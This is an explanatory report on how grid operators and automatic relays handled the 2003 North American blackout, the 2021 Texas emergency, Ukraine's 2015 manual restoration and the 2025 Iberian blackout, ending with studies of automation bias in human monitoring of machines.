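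The Sammis-Star line disconnected at 4:05:57, although it had not touched anything. Its relay checked for short circuits by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers voltage and raises current. A heavy overload can have the same effect. If voltage drops by 10% and current rises by half, the result falls by 40% (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6). The overload brought the result into the range set for a distant fault, so the relay disconnected the line.

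For the next three minutes the grid settled after each loss. Then two more large lines failed in Ohio, and from 4:10:36 the failures came too fast for anyone to follow. Michigan's grid split in two, and a fifth of a second later Cleveland lost its last major link to Pennsylvania. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit now had to travel the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700 within about a second.

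This surge set off relays across the region and broke the grid into islands, areas cut off from one another. By 4:13 more than 508 generators at 265 power plants had shut down.

Automatic load shedding cut roughly 25,000 megawatts of demand across the region, including about 1,750 around Cleveland between 4:10:39 and 4:10:50. The Cleveland cut was larger than the one operators would have needed to make by hand five minutes earlier. But by then the city was losing both its outside supply and its own generators, so the cut could not restore the balance between supply and demand.

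As some relays cut off customers to bring demand down to the remaining supply, others disconnected many generators to protect them from damage, which reduced supply further. Most of New England kept its power because it had separated from the rest of the grid with nearly enough generation to meet its own demand.

The Task Force concluded that people could not have stopped the cascade once it started. It also found that relay settings had reduced the time in which operators might have acted. After the Sammis-Star line disconnected, at least 13 other important lines did too because their relays treated overloads as distant faults. Without those settings, the lines might have stayed in service for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and shed load. Modelling could not establish how long they would have lasted, and operators who had already missed an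 hour of warnings might have missed later ones too. NERC has since required relays on major lines to tolerate much heavier loads before disconnecting them, generally up to 150% of a line's four-hour rating.

### Operators' duties since 2003

NERC's own report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, focused on people and organisations and did not accept the alarm processor's failure as a cause. It noted that investigators of earlier blackouts had found poor tree control, weak operator training and inadequate tools for monitoring the grid. The industry had been slow to act on such findings partly because NERC's standards were voluntary. NERC found seven violations in 2003 but had no power to punish them.

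The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory in both countries, with penalties for violations, according to the press release reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) adds that the inquiry called for better training and certification of operators. The US Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Fines can now exceed $1 million per violation per day.

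Certification was not new. The operators at FirstEnergy and MISO all held NERC certificates in 2003, but the test covered basic operations and offered little on emergencies. Authority to shed load was not new either, but NERC made it more explicit. An early mandatory standard, PER-001, asked companies for written evidence that operators could cut off customers without approval from more senior staff. NERC later retired PER-001 and replaced it with a broader duty to act. Under the current standards, a company that operates a transmission grid must:

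- staff its control room with certified operators (PER-003) and train them for their particular tasks, with simulated emergencies for those who manage the most critical limits (PER-005)
- act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by giving instructions that others must follow unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible (TOP-001)
- assess the state of its grid, including the effect of possible further losses, at least every 30 minutes (TOP-001)
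- have a way of telling its operators when the alarm program has failed (TOP-010)
- have a plan for shedding load by hand quickly enough to deal with an emergency (EOP-011).

The duties on alarms and regular assessments address the Ohio failure most directly. FirstEnergy's operators already had the right to disconnect customers, as operators in Texas did in 2021, but they did not know they needed to. If they had been warned at 2:14 that their alarms had stopped, they would have had 51 minutes to set up another way to monitor the grid before the first of the three lines failed.

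## Operators acting by hand: Texas in 2021 and Ukraine in 2015

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, operators in Texas disconnected customers in time to save the grid, which operators in Ohio had failed to do in 2003. Between 1:20 and 2:00 a.m. they ordered cuts of 10,500 megawatts, about a sixth of demand. Many of those customers then went without power for days in freezing weather. In Ukraine in December 2015, utility staff used manual switching to reconnect customers after a cyberattack.

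### The night of 15 February

ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid that serves most of the state. The fullest account of its emergency is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator. ERCOT's grid is not synchronised with its neighbours' grids, and it could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. Two neighbouring grid operators, also short of power, imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from further east and had to cut off far fewer customers, for a few hours at a time.

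Demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts at 8 p.m. on 14 February. From about 10 p.m. power plants began failing faster, and ERCOT lost some 6,000 megawatts in three hours, mostly because equipment froze. Operators first called on customers who had agreed in advance to reduce their use. At 1:18 a.m. the reserves that could respond to a fall in frequency dropped below the required minimum of 1,430 megawatts, and two minutes later operators ordered the first load shedding.

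By then most governors had little or no spare capacity. When a generator producing just 133 megawatts failed at 1:18, frequency fell by 0.031 hertz within seconds.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (hertz) | What happened | Total cut ordered (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | Operators order a cut of 1,000 megawatts | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | Frequency briefly returns to normal | 1,000 |
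| 1:45 | 59.820 | Operators order another 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | Operators order another 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 | Nine-minute limit for generators starts to run | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | Lowest point | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | Operators order another 3,500 | 8,500 |
| 1:55 | 59.401 | Frequency rises above the generators' limit | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | – | Operators order another 2,000 | 10,500 |
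| 2:02 | Above 60 | Frequency is back to normal | 10,500 |

ERCOT's rules allow generators to disconnect themselves after nine minutes at or below 59.4 hertz. Frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds (S&P Global, 2021). That was 4 minutes and 37 seconds short of the nine-minute limit, according to ERCOT officials (KUT, 2021).

A member of Congress later asked ERCOT how the grid had come within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of collapsing. In its written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), ERCOT said only that a blackout could have occurred if it had not cut demand. FERC and NERC estimated that about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected at the end of the nine minutes, which might have blacked out the whole grid.

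The operators had less time to decide than these figures suggest, because companies need several minutes to carry out an order to cut power to customers. Recorded demand was slightly higher at 1:55 than at 1:50, although the operators had ordered a cut of 3,000 megawatts in between. Demand then fell about 6,800 megawatts by 2:09. The 1:50 order was therefore probably a major reason that frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz, and the operators issued it one minute before the time limit started to run.

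The operators might have acted sooner. Frequency began to fall again at 1:35, and more than 1,500 megawatts of generation failed over the next nine minutes, but they waited until 1:45 to order another cut, of only 1,000 megawatts. FERC and NERC judged that ERCOT had used load shedding correctly, though they found that the first small cuts could not keep up with the failures. A larger cut at 1:35 would have left a wider margin, but it would have meant disconnecting people in severe cold based on a forecast, and the previous cut had brought frequency back to normal within six minutes.

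The rescue also caused a 933-megawatt coal unit to shut down. As frequency rose quickly from its low point, the unit's controls reduced the flow of steam to its turbine, and pressure built up in the boiler faster than the plant could release it.

### How manual and automatic load shedding divide the work

Automatic load-shedding relays typically act within half a second. Grid operators therefore rely on them when frequency falls quickly and usually shed load by hand when it falls slowly. The table shows ERCOT's settings for customers and its limits for generators.

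| Frequency (hertz) | Customers relays must have cut off | Minimum time before generators may disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 59.4 | None | No automatic disconnection |
| 59.4 | None | 9 minutes |
| 59.3 | 5% of demand | 9 minutes |
| 58.9 | 15% | 9 minutes |
| 58.5 | 25% | 9 minutes |
| 58.4 | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 58.0 | 25% | 2 seconds |
| 57.5 | 25% | None |

The first automatic cut would have come at 59.3 hertz and disconnected about 3,100 megawatts at that night's demand. The lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 hertz. A few relays still disconnected about 276 megawatts because the frequency was so close to their setting.

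Between 59.4 and 59.3 hertz, the time limit for generators runs but the relays do not cut off customers. The Texas grid spent more than four minutes in this range. If frequency had stayed at 59.35 hertz, the relays would not have acted during the nine minutes before the limit expired, and then about 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected at almost the same time. The relays' three steps together cover 25% of demand, or about 15,400 megawatts that night, so they might not have restored the balance even if they had all worked perfectly. A sudden automatic cut could also have pushed voltage or frequency too high and caused more generators to disconnect. FERC and NERC said only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

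This is good evidence for human oversight, since the operators prevented a danger that the automatic defences did not cover. But engineers could have covered it by setting some relays to act after a few minutes at 59.4 hertz. The operators also had a much easier task than FirstEnergy's staff, because they could see from a single reliable number that the whole grid was in trouble. Their rules specified when to start shedding load, but they had to judge how much to shed.

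Manual cuts can also use up customers that automatic cuts rely on. Some large users in Texas have equipment that disconnects them if the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 hertz. ERCOT's operators called on many of these users at 1:11 a.m., which reduced demand by 423 megawatts but left less automatic protection when the frequency fell afterward. The same problem arose later that day on a much larger scale.

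### Why the outages did not rotate

ERCOT's cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts on the evening of 15 February and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The operators did not cause the shortage. For over two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, so many customers would have lost power whatever the operators did. Ice and snow also brought down power lines. But the harm depended heavily on how the companies spread the outages. They had planned to rotate the outages so that no area would go without power for long.

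The plans assumed much smaller and shorter cuts. Companies tried not to disconnect circuits that served hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and they had to keep circuits carrying at least 25% of demand ready for automatic load shedding. If they spread the cuts evenly over the remaining circuits:

share of time without power = demand to be cut ÷ demand on the circuits available for rotation

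Suppose a company protects circuits with 30% of its demand and reserves another 25% for the relays, which leaves 45% for rotation. To cut 5% of demand, it would disconnect each available circuit for about 2.7 hours a day. To cut 28%, roughly the share ERCOT cut at the peak, it would disconnect each one for about 15 hours a day. If the protected circuits carried 47% of demand instead of 30%, only 28% would be left for rotation, and the same cut would keep every available circuit off all day.

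Austin's municipal utility reached that point. Its general manager said it had nothing left to switch off to bring other customers back. Restoring a circuit after a long outage in cold weather is also difficult, because heaters and other appliances all start at once and can draw much more current than the circuit's normal peak.

To meet ERCOT's orders, some companies switched off circuits they had reserved for automatic load shedding. ERCOT's operators told them several times to use the second of the three steps, set for 58.9 hertz. FERC and NERC would have preferred starting with the last step, at 58.5 hertz, because the frequency was least likely to fall that far.

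Other companies may have reserved more than they needed. At one, the reserved circuits at times carried over 60% of the demand still connected, because so many other circuits were already off. The company could have rotated some of the reserved circuits and still met the 25% rule, but its staff would have needed live measurements of the load on each circuit to do this safely.

### Who chose which customers lost power

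ERCOT's operators chose only how many megawatts to cut. A preset formula divided each order among the transmission companies, with 36% going to Oncor and 25% to CenterPoint, the two largest. Those companies and the local distributors decided which circuits to disconnect, mostly by following plans they had already made. A single circuit can serve a hospital and the homes around it, so some households kept their power while others nearby had none for days.

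The plans relied on information from customers. State rules recognised several kinds of critical customer, including people who depend on medical equipment at home, but an industrial site had to notify its electricity company to get this status. Most of the gas producers and processors the inquiry surveyed had not done so. One reason may have been that the application form excluded "field services", a category that usually included gas producers.

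Cutting power to these facilities reduced the supply of gas to power plants. ERCOT did not foresee this, because it did not decide which circuits to switch off. At least one gas producer had signed up some of its sites as customers that ERCOT could disconnect in an emergency.

This feedback between gas and electricity worsened the shortage but did not start it. Loss of power accounted for a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production during the storm, while freezing and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58%. Some of the power losses came from storm damage, and FERC and NERC could not separate those losses from the deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired generators that had trouble with their fuel supply, 60% had failed or reduced their output by 14 February, before ERCOT cut off any customers.

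Two companies in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool handled the problem better. During the emergency, their staff contacted gas companies and either kept the gas companies' power on or checked that they had their own generators. A fixed list of circuits can't provide this kind of judgement, but exercising it takes time. The Southwest Power Pool shed at most 2,718 megawatts, while ERCOT's operators had to order more than that shed within one minute.

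It's hard to say who should be held responsible for an outage in a particular home. ERCOT decided how much power to cut without knowing which customers would lose it, and the companies chose which circuits to shut off but had no say in the total. Although people controlled every stage, no one person weighed the harm to a household against the benefit to the grid.

### Ukraine's restoration by hand

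On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computer systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut power to customers by remote control. A US government team that later interviewed the companies' staff put the number affected at about 225,000. Since the staff could no longer trust or use their remote controls, crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. They restored power to everyone within about six hours. Two months later, the companies had not fully recovered their remote controls and were still doing some of this work by hand.

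The crews succeeded partly because the power plants and main transmission lines were still working, so electricity could flow again once the breakers were closed. Manual switching could not have ended the Texas emergency, because there was too little power to supply everyone. After a complete blackout, it would be only one step in rebuilding the grid.

The method also depends on breakers that work without the central computers, and on staff who know how to operate them safely. The number of crews matters too:

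hours to restore power ≈ substations to visit ÷ number of crews × hours per visit

If crews must visit 30 substations and each visit takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can finish in three hours, but three crews need ten hours. A company that has relied on remote control for years may have kept its manual switches but no longer have enough people to use them quickly.

### Whether operators still practise

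Some Texas companies still had to send staff out to disconnect circuits by hand during the 2021 emergency, which took a long time. FERC and NERC recommended more remote-controlled switches, which could cut off part of a circuit while keeping a hospital on it connected, and programs that rotate outages on a timer. These tools would have helped in Texas, but they would also give crews fewer chances to practise the manual switching that restored power in Ukraine, and an attacker who disabled the control system could make the tools useless.

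Rehearsals can compensate for this, but they are easy to cancel. ERCOT did not hold its usual load-shedding drills before the winter of 2020–21 because of the pandemic, although it did hold a training session on restarting the grid after a blackout. Its operators coped without the drills, but a realistic one might have exposed the companies' trouble with rotating outages. MISO, by contrast, practised load-shedding instructions with its local companies every month.

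More recent work on training focuses on how operators think. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes exercises for staff from four utilities in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. A trainer asked the operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected to happen next. The operators tended to move quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response. They had difficulty managing alarms, especially when they rotated between workstations. Fallon suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

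The laboratory is now developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking, which utilities' staff can count towards their NERC certification. Researchers plan to record which screens an operator opens after a fault and compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = correct steps ÷ (correct steps + unnecessary steps + missed steps)

If the ideal sequence has five steps and an operator takes four of them plus one unnecessary step, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. A second score measures whether the operator took the correct steps in the right order. These measures could reveal bad habits that a written test would miss. They work less well in situations nobody planned for, because an operator who finds a good solution outside the ideal sequence would lose marks.

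The exercises Fallon describes also take place entirely in a control room, so they can't test whether a utility still has enough field staff to reach its substations, or whether those staff could restore power without remote controls.

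## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The Spanish grid collapsed about 90 seconds after the final voltage rise began, too quickly for any manual control its operators had. Operators had about an hour to prevent a blackout in Ohio in 2003 and several minutes in Texas in 2021. The Iberian blackout is the strongest evidence from any blackout against relying on people for fast control. It is weaker evidence against human oversight in general, because slower human decisions, some made years earlier, had also left the grid exposed.

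The fullest investigation is an expert panel's 472-page final report, which ENTSO-E published on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) names many of the panel's 49 members. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, but it also included one member from Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, and three from the CNMC, Spain's energy regulator. Both organisations had a stake in the findings. The panel left questions of liability to national authorities, according to ENTSO-E's summary for journalists, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

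### Why voltage can rise out of control

Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains the physics for readers who are not engineers. Coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage around them, and capacitors supply it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line does both at once:

net reactive power supplied = (capacitive effect × voltage²) − (inductive effect × current²)

The first term hardly changes during the day, but the second depends heavily on how much power the line carries. The table shows a made-up 400-kilovolt line that always supplies 120 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power).

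| Power carried (megawatts) | Reactive power absorbed (Mvar) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 240 | Absorbs 120 |
| 600 | 135 | Absorbs 15 |
| 400 | 60 | Supplies 60 |
| 200 | 15 | Supplies 105 |

A lightly loaded line therefore raises voltage. Operators sometimes switch lines off at night so that the remaining lines carry more current and absorb more reactive power.

If lines supply too much reactive power, something nearby has to absorb it. Generators in conventional power stations can do this smoothly. Grid companies also use reactors, which are large coils that staff or software can connect and disconnect but not adjust gradually. The inverters that link solar and wind plants to the grid can also absorb reactive power if their settings allow it.

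Relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage gets too high, to protect its equipment. If the plant was absorbing reactive power, it stops doing so. The lines that carried its output also absorb less, because they are less loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at neighbouring plants. In Spain, the failure spread through rising voltage as each plant disconnected, rather than through overloaded lines as in Ohio.

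Suppose five plants have relays set to disconnect them at 421, 423, 426, 429 and 432 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. At 420 kilovolts, all five keep running. If the voltage then rises by 1 kilovolt, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 424 and disconnects the second, and so on until all five are disconnected and the voltage is 436. If the first relay had been set at 425, no plant would have disconnected. A fast enough device could also stop the cascade by lowering the voltage by 2 kilovolts after the first disconnection, before the second relay acted. The voltage would then be 422, and the other four plants would keep running.

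### The morning and the oscillations

There were warning signs before the blackout. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) describes abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, which pushed a Spanish nuclear plant to one of its operating limits, and again on 22 and 24 April. On 28 April, the day of the blackout, the voltage was unstable from about 9 a.m., and the expert panel dated the first significant variations to 10:30. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, noted that voltage reacted far too strongly to changes in generation and to operators' actions.

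None of this broke the main rule that operators rely on, which is that the grid must be able to survive the loss of any one line or generator. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid companies' calculations that morning showed that it could. Voltage limits didn't help much either, because a voltage can change dangerously fast while staying within them.

Ten conventional power stations were available to control the voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants were, and stations elsewhere were too far away to make up for the shortage there.

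At 12:03 p.m. power and voltage began to oscillate. The first oscillation lasted about five minutes and came from the controls of a solar or wind plant. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. It was a well-known type in which generators in Spain and Portugal speed up and slow down slightly relative to those in eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France stopped these swings before they grew, under a protocol the two countries had agreed in advance. The table, based on Bialek's account, shows how each measure affected the voltage.

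| Measure | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting ten lines | Strengthen the grid | Raised it, because each line carried less power |
| Reducing exports to France | Reduce long-distance flows | Raised it, for the same reason |
| Disconnecting some reactors | Correct low voltage and damp the swings | Raised it, because the reactors no longer absorbed reactive power |
| Making the direct-current link to France carry constant power | Damp the swings | No direct effect, but Spain kept exporting while its own plants failed |

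By 12:32 the measures had damped the oscillations, and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, the normal upper limit in most of Europe. But they had also left the grid closer to another problem. The operators followed the agreed procedure and the voltage stayed within limits, so it would be unfair to call this a mistake given what they knew. It is still evidence against treating a skilled person's intervention as a safe default.

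The grid operators also tried to control the voltage. Reconnecting reactors helped steady it until 12:32. At about 12:26, they ordered another conventional power station to start, but it needed about an hour and a half, according to Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout*.

### The last 90 seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed chronology based on the final report.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
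|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller solar and wind units totalling 208 megawatts reduce output or disconnect, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
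| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Losing the first 500 megawatts of generation did more harm than the size of the loss suggests, because these plants had also been absorbing reactive power. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed it in a constant ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a typical power factor of 0.98 the ratio is about 0.2, so the grid lost about 100 Mvar of absorption. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 Mvar.

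Just before that disconnection, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, which would have appeared within limits on a control-room screen. The relays measured voltage elsewhere, often inside a plant or on the low-voltage side of a transformer, where it could be too high even when the main grid's voltage was acceptable.

The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. An operator would have had even less time than that, because only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism with Europe. In that time, the operator would have had to notice the event, recognise an unfamiliar kind of cascade, choose a reactor and switch it on. The overvoltage was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's official incident scale, which requires voltage to be more than 10% above its nominal level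 for more than 30 seconds. It was above that level for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

The grid's automatic defences, which engineers had designed for a shortage of power, did not prevent the blackout either, as this emergency began with too much voltage. Relays disconnected customers as frequency fell, but those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Investigators found that the relays had worked as designed and that blocking them would not have prevented the blackout. More spinning mass on the grid, which slows changes in frequency, would also not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

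Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900. Together that is about half of what North America lost in 2003.

### What left the grid so exposed

Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, during the oscillations. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

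It is less clear how much automatic reactors alone would have achieved. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had operated correctly and that such fixed devices can't replace the continuous control that power stations are supposed to provide. The panel partly supports this view. It found that in the last 38 seconds only continuously adjusting equipment, such as generators under voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise. Automatic reactors would probably have had to act earlier in the minute. But the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and 42% of the reactors' capacity would have been a substantial addition.

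Operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were absorbing or supplying, pv magazine reported, so they could see the voltage rising but not how much more generators could do to control it. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distributors could see the output of most small rooftop solar installations, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

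Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as expected. Spanish rules required their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, and several large generators fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and companies paid no penalty for missing the target. Some plants seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings instead of the full range the grid rules required.

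Renewable plants were following Spanish rules when they ran at a fixed power factor, although their inverters could have responded to voltage, as those in Portugal and Great Britain do. Conditions were similar in Portugal, where solar and wind plants larger than 1 megawatt help to control voltage. No Portuguese plant disconnected until 12:33:18, when the collapse in Spain was already under way. The amount of renewable power in Spain therefore does not fully explain the blackout, although it became the subject of a political argument afterwards. Damian Cortinas, the head of ENTSO-E, told reporters that there was "no single cause", according to Euronews (2026).

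Spain also allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while its generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left a margin of zero or 5 kilovolts, compared with 15 or 20 under the usual European limit of 420. Many relays were set to disconnect plants below the required voltage, or to disconnect them instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. At least ten disconnections broke the rules that applied to them.

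ENTSO-E's account of the causes includes no AI system. The relays and the plants running at a constant power factor followed fixed rules, so the blackout is evidence about the speed of events on a modern grid, not about machine learning. It also shows that automation alone is not a remedy, because badly set automatic relays disconnected plants that the grid needed, faster than anyone could have overruled them.

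### Restoring power

Staff had far more time to act once the grid was down. They fully restored Portugal's grid by 12:22 a.m. the next day, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid by about 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours. They used power from France and Morocco and from black-start power stations within Spain. Several attempts to restart regions from within failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

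Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* summarises the CNMC's report of 30 September 2026 on the recovery. The report called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the full process. The nine hydroelectric stations the CNMC inspected had passed tests of starting without outside power, but those tests left out the harder step of connecting customers. On the day, some generators vibrated or shut down because the first loads were too small. Some power stations in the recovery plans were unavailable, and several plans dated from 2016 and 2017. One distributor temporarily lost remote control of some substations and sent crews to operate them on site, as the Ukrainian companies had done in 2015.

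### Automation, monitoring and coordination

The panel made more than 20 recommendations. Those that call for more automation deal mainly with the speed of the voltage rise:

- Grid companies should control reactors automatically.
- Generators, including solar and wind plants, should adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible instead of keeping it in a fixed ratio to output.
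- Automatic defence plans should react to fast voltage changes as well as to falling frequency.
- Small solar installations should stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

Other recommendations would give operators a real-time view of the remaining reactive power reserves, indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes, and more high-resolution sensors to detect oscillations and locate their source. These tools would help mainly in the hours before a collapse. An operator who had known at 11 a.m. how little reserve was left could have called for another power station then, with an hour and a half remaining, which would have been just enough time.

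Albustami and Taha propose a tool for this earlier stage. For each possible event, including an operator's own switching, their software calculates the voltage at every relay and predicts which plants would disconnect. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the Iberian cascade, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection before voltage controls could respond. Such a tool might have warned operators that damping the oscillations was using up their voltage margin. Testing it on a real grid would be harder because it requires data on relay settings and small generators that investigators struggled to obtain even after the blackout.

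The panel also wants grid companies, distributors and power producers to practise emergencies together, and to hold joint restoration training and realistic black-start tests at least every three years. Control rooms and key power stations should have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. Grid companies should also check that plants' relay settings match the grid's needs, and Spain should keep its voltage within the normal European range.

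The panel's recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has begun to act on some of the same problems. Red Eléctrica started authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. It has also run the grid more cautiously since the blackout, puts the cost of doing so at €783 million, and has begun to scale back these precautions, according to El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026).

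### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica blamed power companies for failing to absorb the reactive power that the rules required. It said it had planned for 28 April, as for any other day, assuming that every plant would comply. The companies' trade association, Aelec, replied that Red Eléctrica was responsible for providing enough means to control voltage, the Energy Institute reported. A study that Aelec commissioned also criticised the operators for reconnecting lines and making changes to the link with France, according to Strategic Energy Europe. In June 2025, the Spanish government's inquiry also found fault with the planning, Argus Media reported.

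Each side had an obvious interest in its answer, but the panel's findings partly support both. Some power stations did fail to meet their requirements, and Red Eléctrica relied on them without being able to see in real time whether they were complying. Assuming full compliance is a risky way to run a grid when there is no penalty for non-compliance.

The regulator's role is also disputed. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) argues that the root cause was institutional, because regulatory barriers kept renewable plants from using voltage controls they already had. The regulator, the CNMC, took almost five years to approve the rule that now lets them do so. In September 2026 Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that the regulator was not to blame. He said the existing rules were clear and companies should have followed them. He attributed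 the delay to objections from companies, some with a financial interest in stopping the change. But he acknowledged that the rule had not seemed urgent, because nobody had imagined poor voltage control could black out the whole country.

In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the large power companies for alleged "serious" ones. In October it expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

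The CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines by 3 December 2026, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). All were for minor breaches, and none was final. Only three of the more than sixty cases involved alleged very serious breaches, by Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the power company Iberdrola, and ANAT. Many of the cases concern conduct before 28 April 2025, so a fine in one of them would not establish that the company helped cause the blackout.

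## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

In 2003 operators in Ohio trusted alarms that had silently failed, and in 2022 a Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. Accidents like these can't show how often people miss a machine's mistakes, because nobody counts the mistakes that people catch. In an experiment, researchers can plant mistakes and measure how often people notice them.

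### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and gets little practice for either.

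Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and someone who has to take over suddenly must make decisions without that knowledge. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

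Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Companies sometimes require operators to keep a log so they will pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

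Bainbridge's last point, and the hardest to answer, is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

Bainbridge's paper concerns process plants and aircraft, and supports its argument with other people's studies. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it cost, so she did not conclude that people should always be in charge. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the plant.

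### Missed events and wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow the machine's advice although other information contradicts it. Skitka measured both kinds of error in work with Kathleen Mosier and others, reported to NASA in *Automation*.

Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with some figures calculated by subtraction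 from the published ones.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, so they were not following it out of blind faith.

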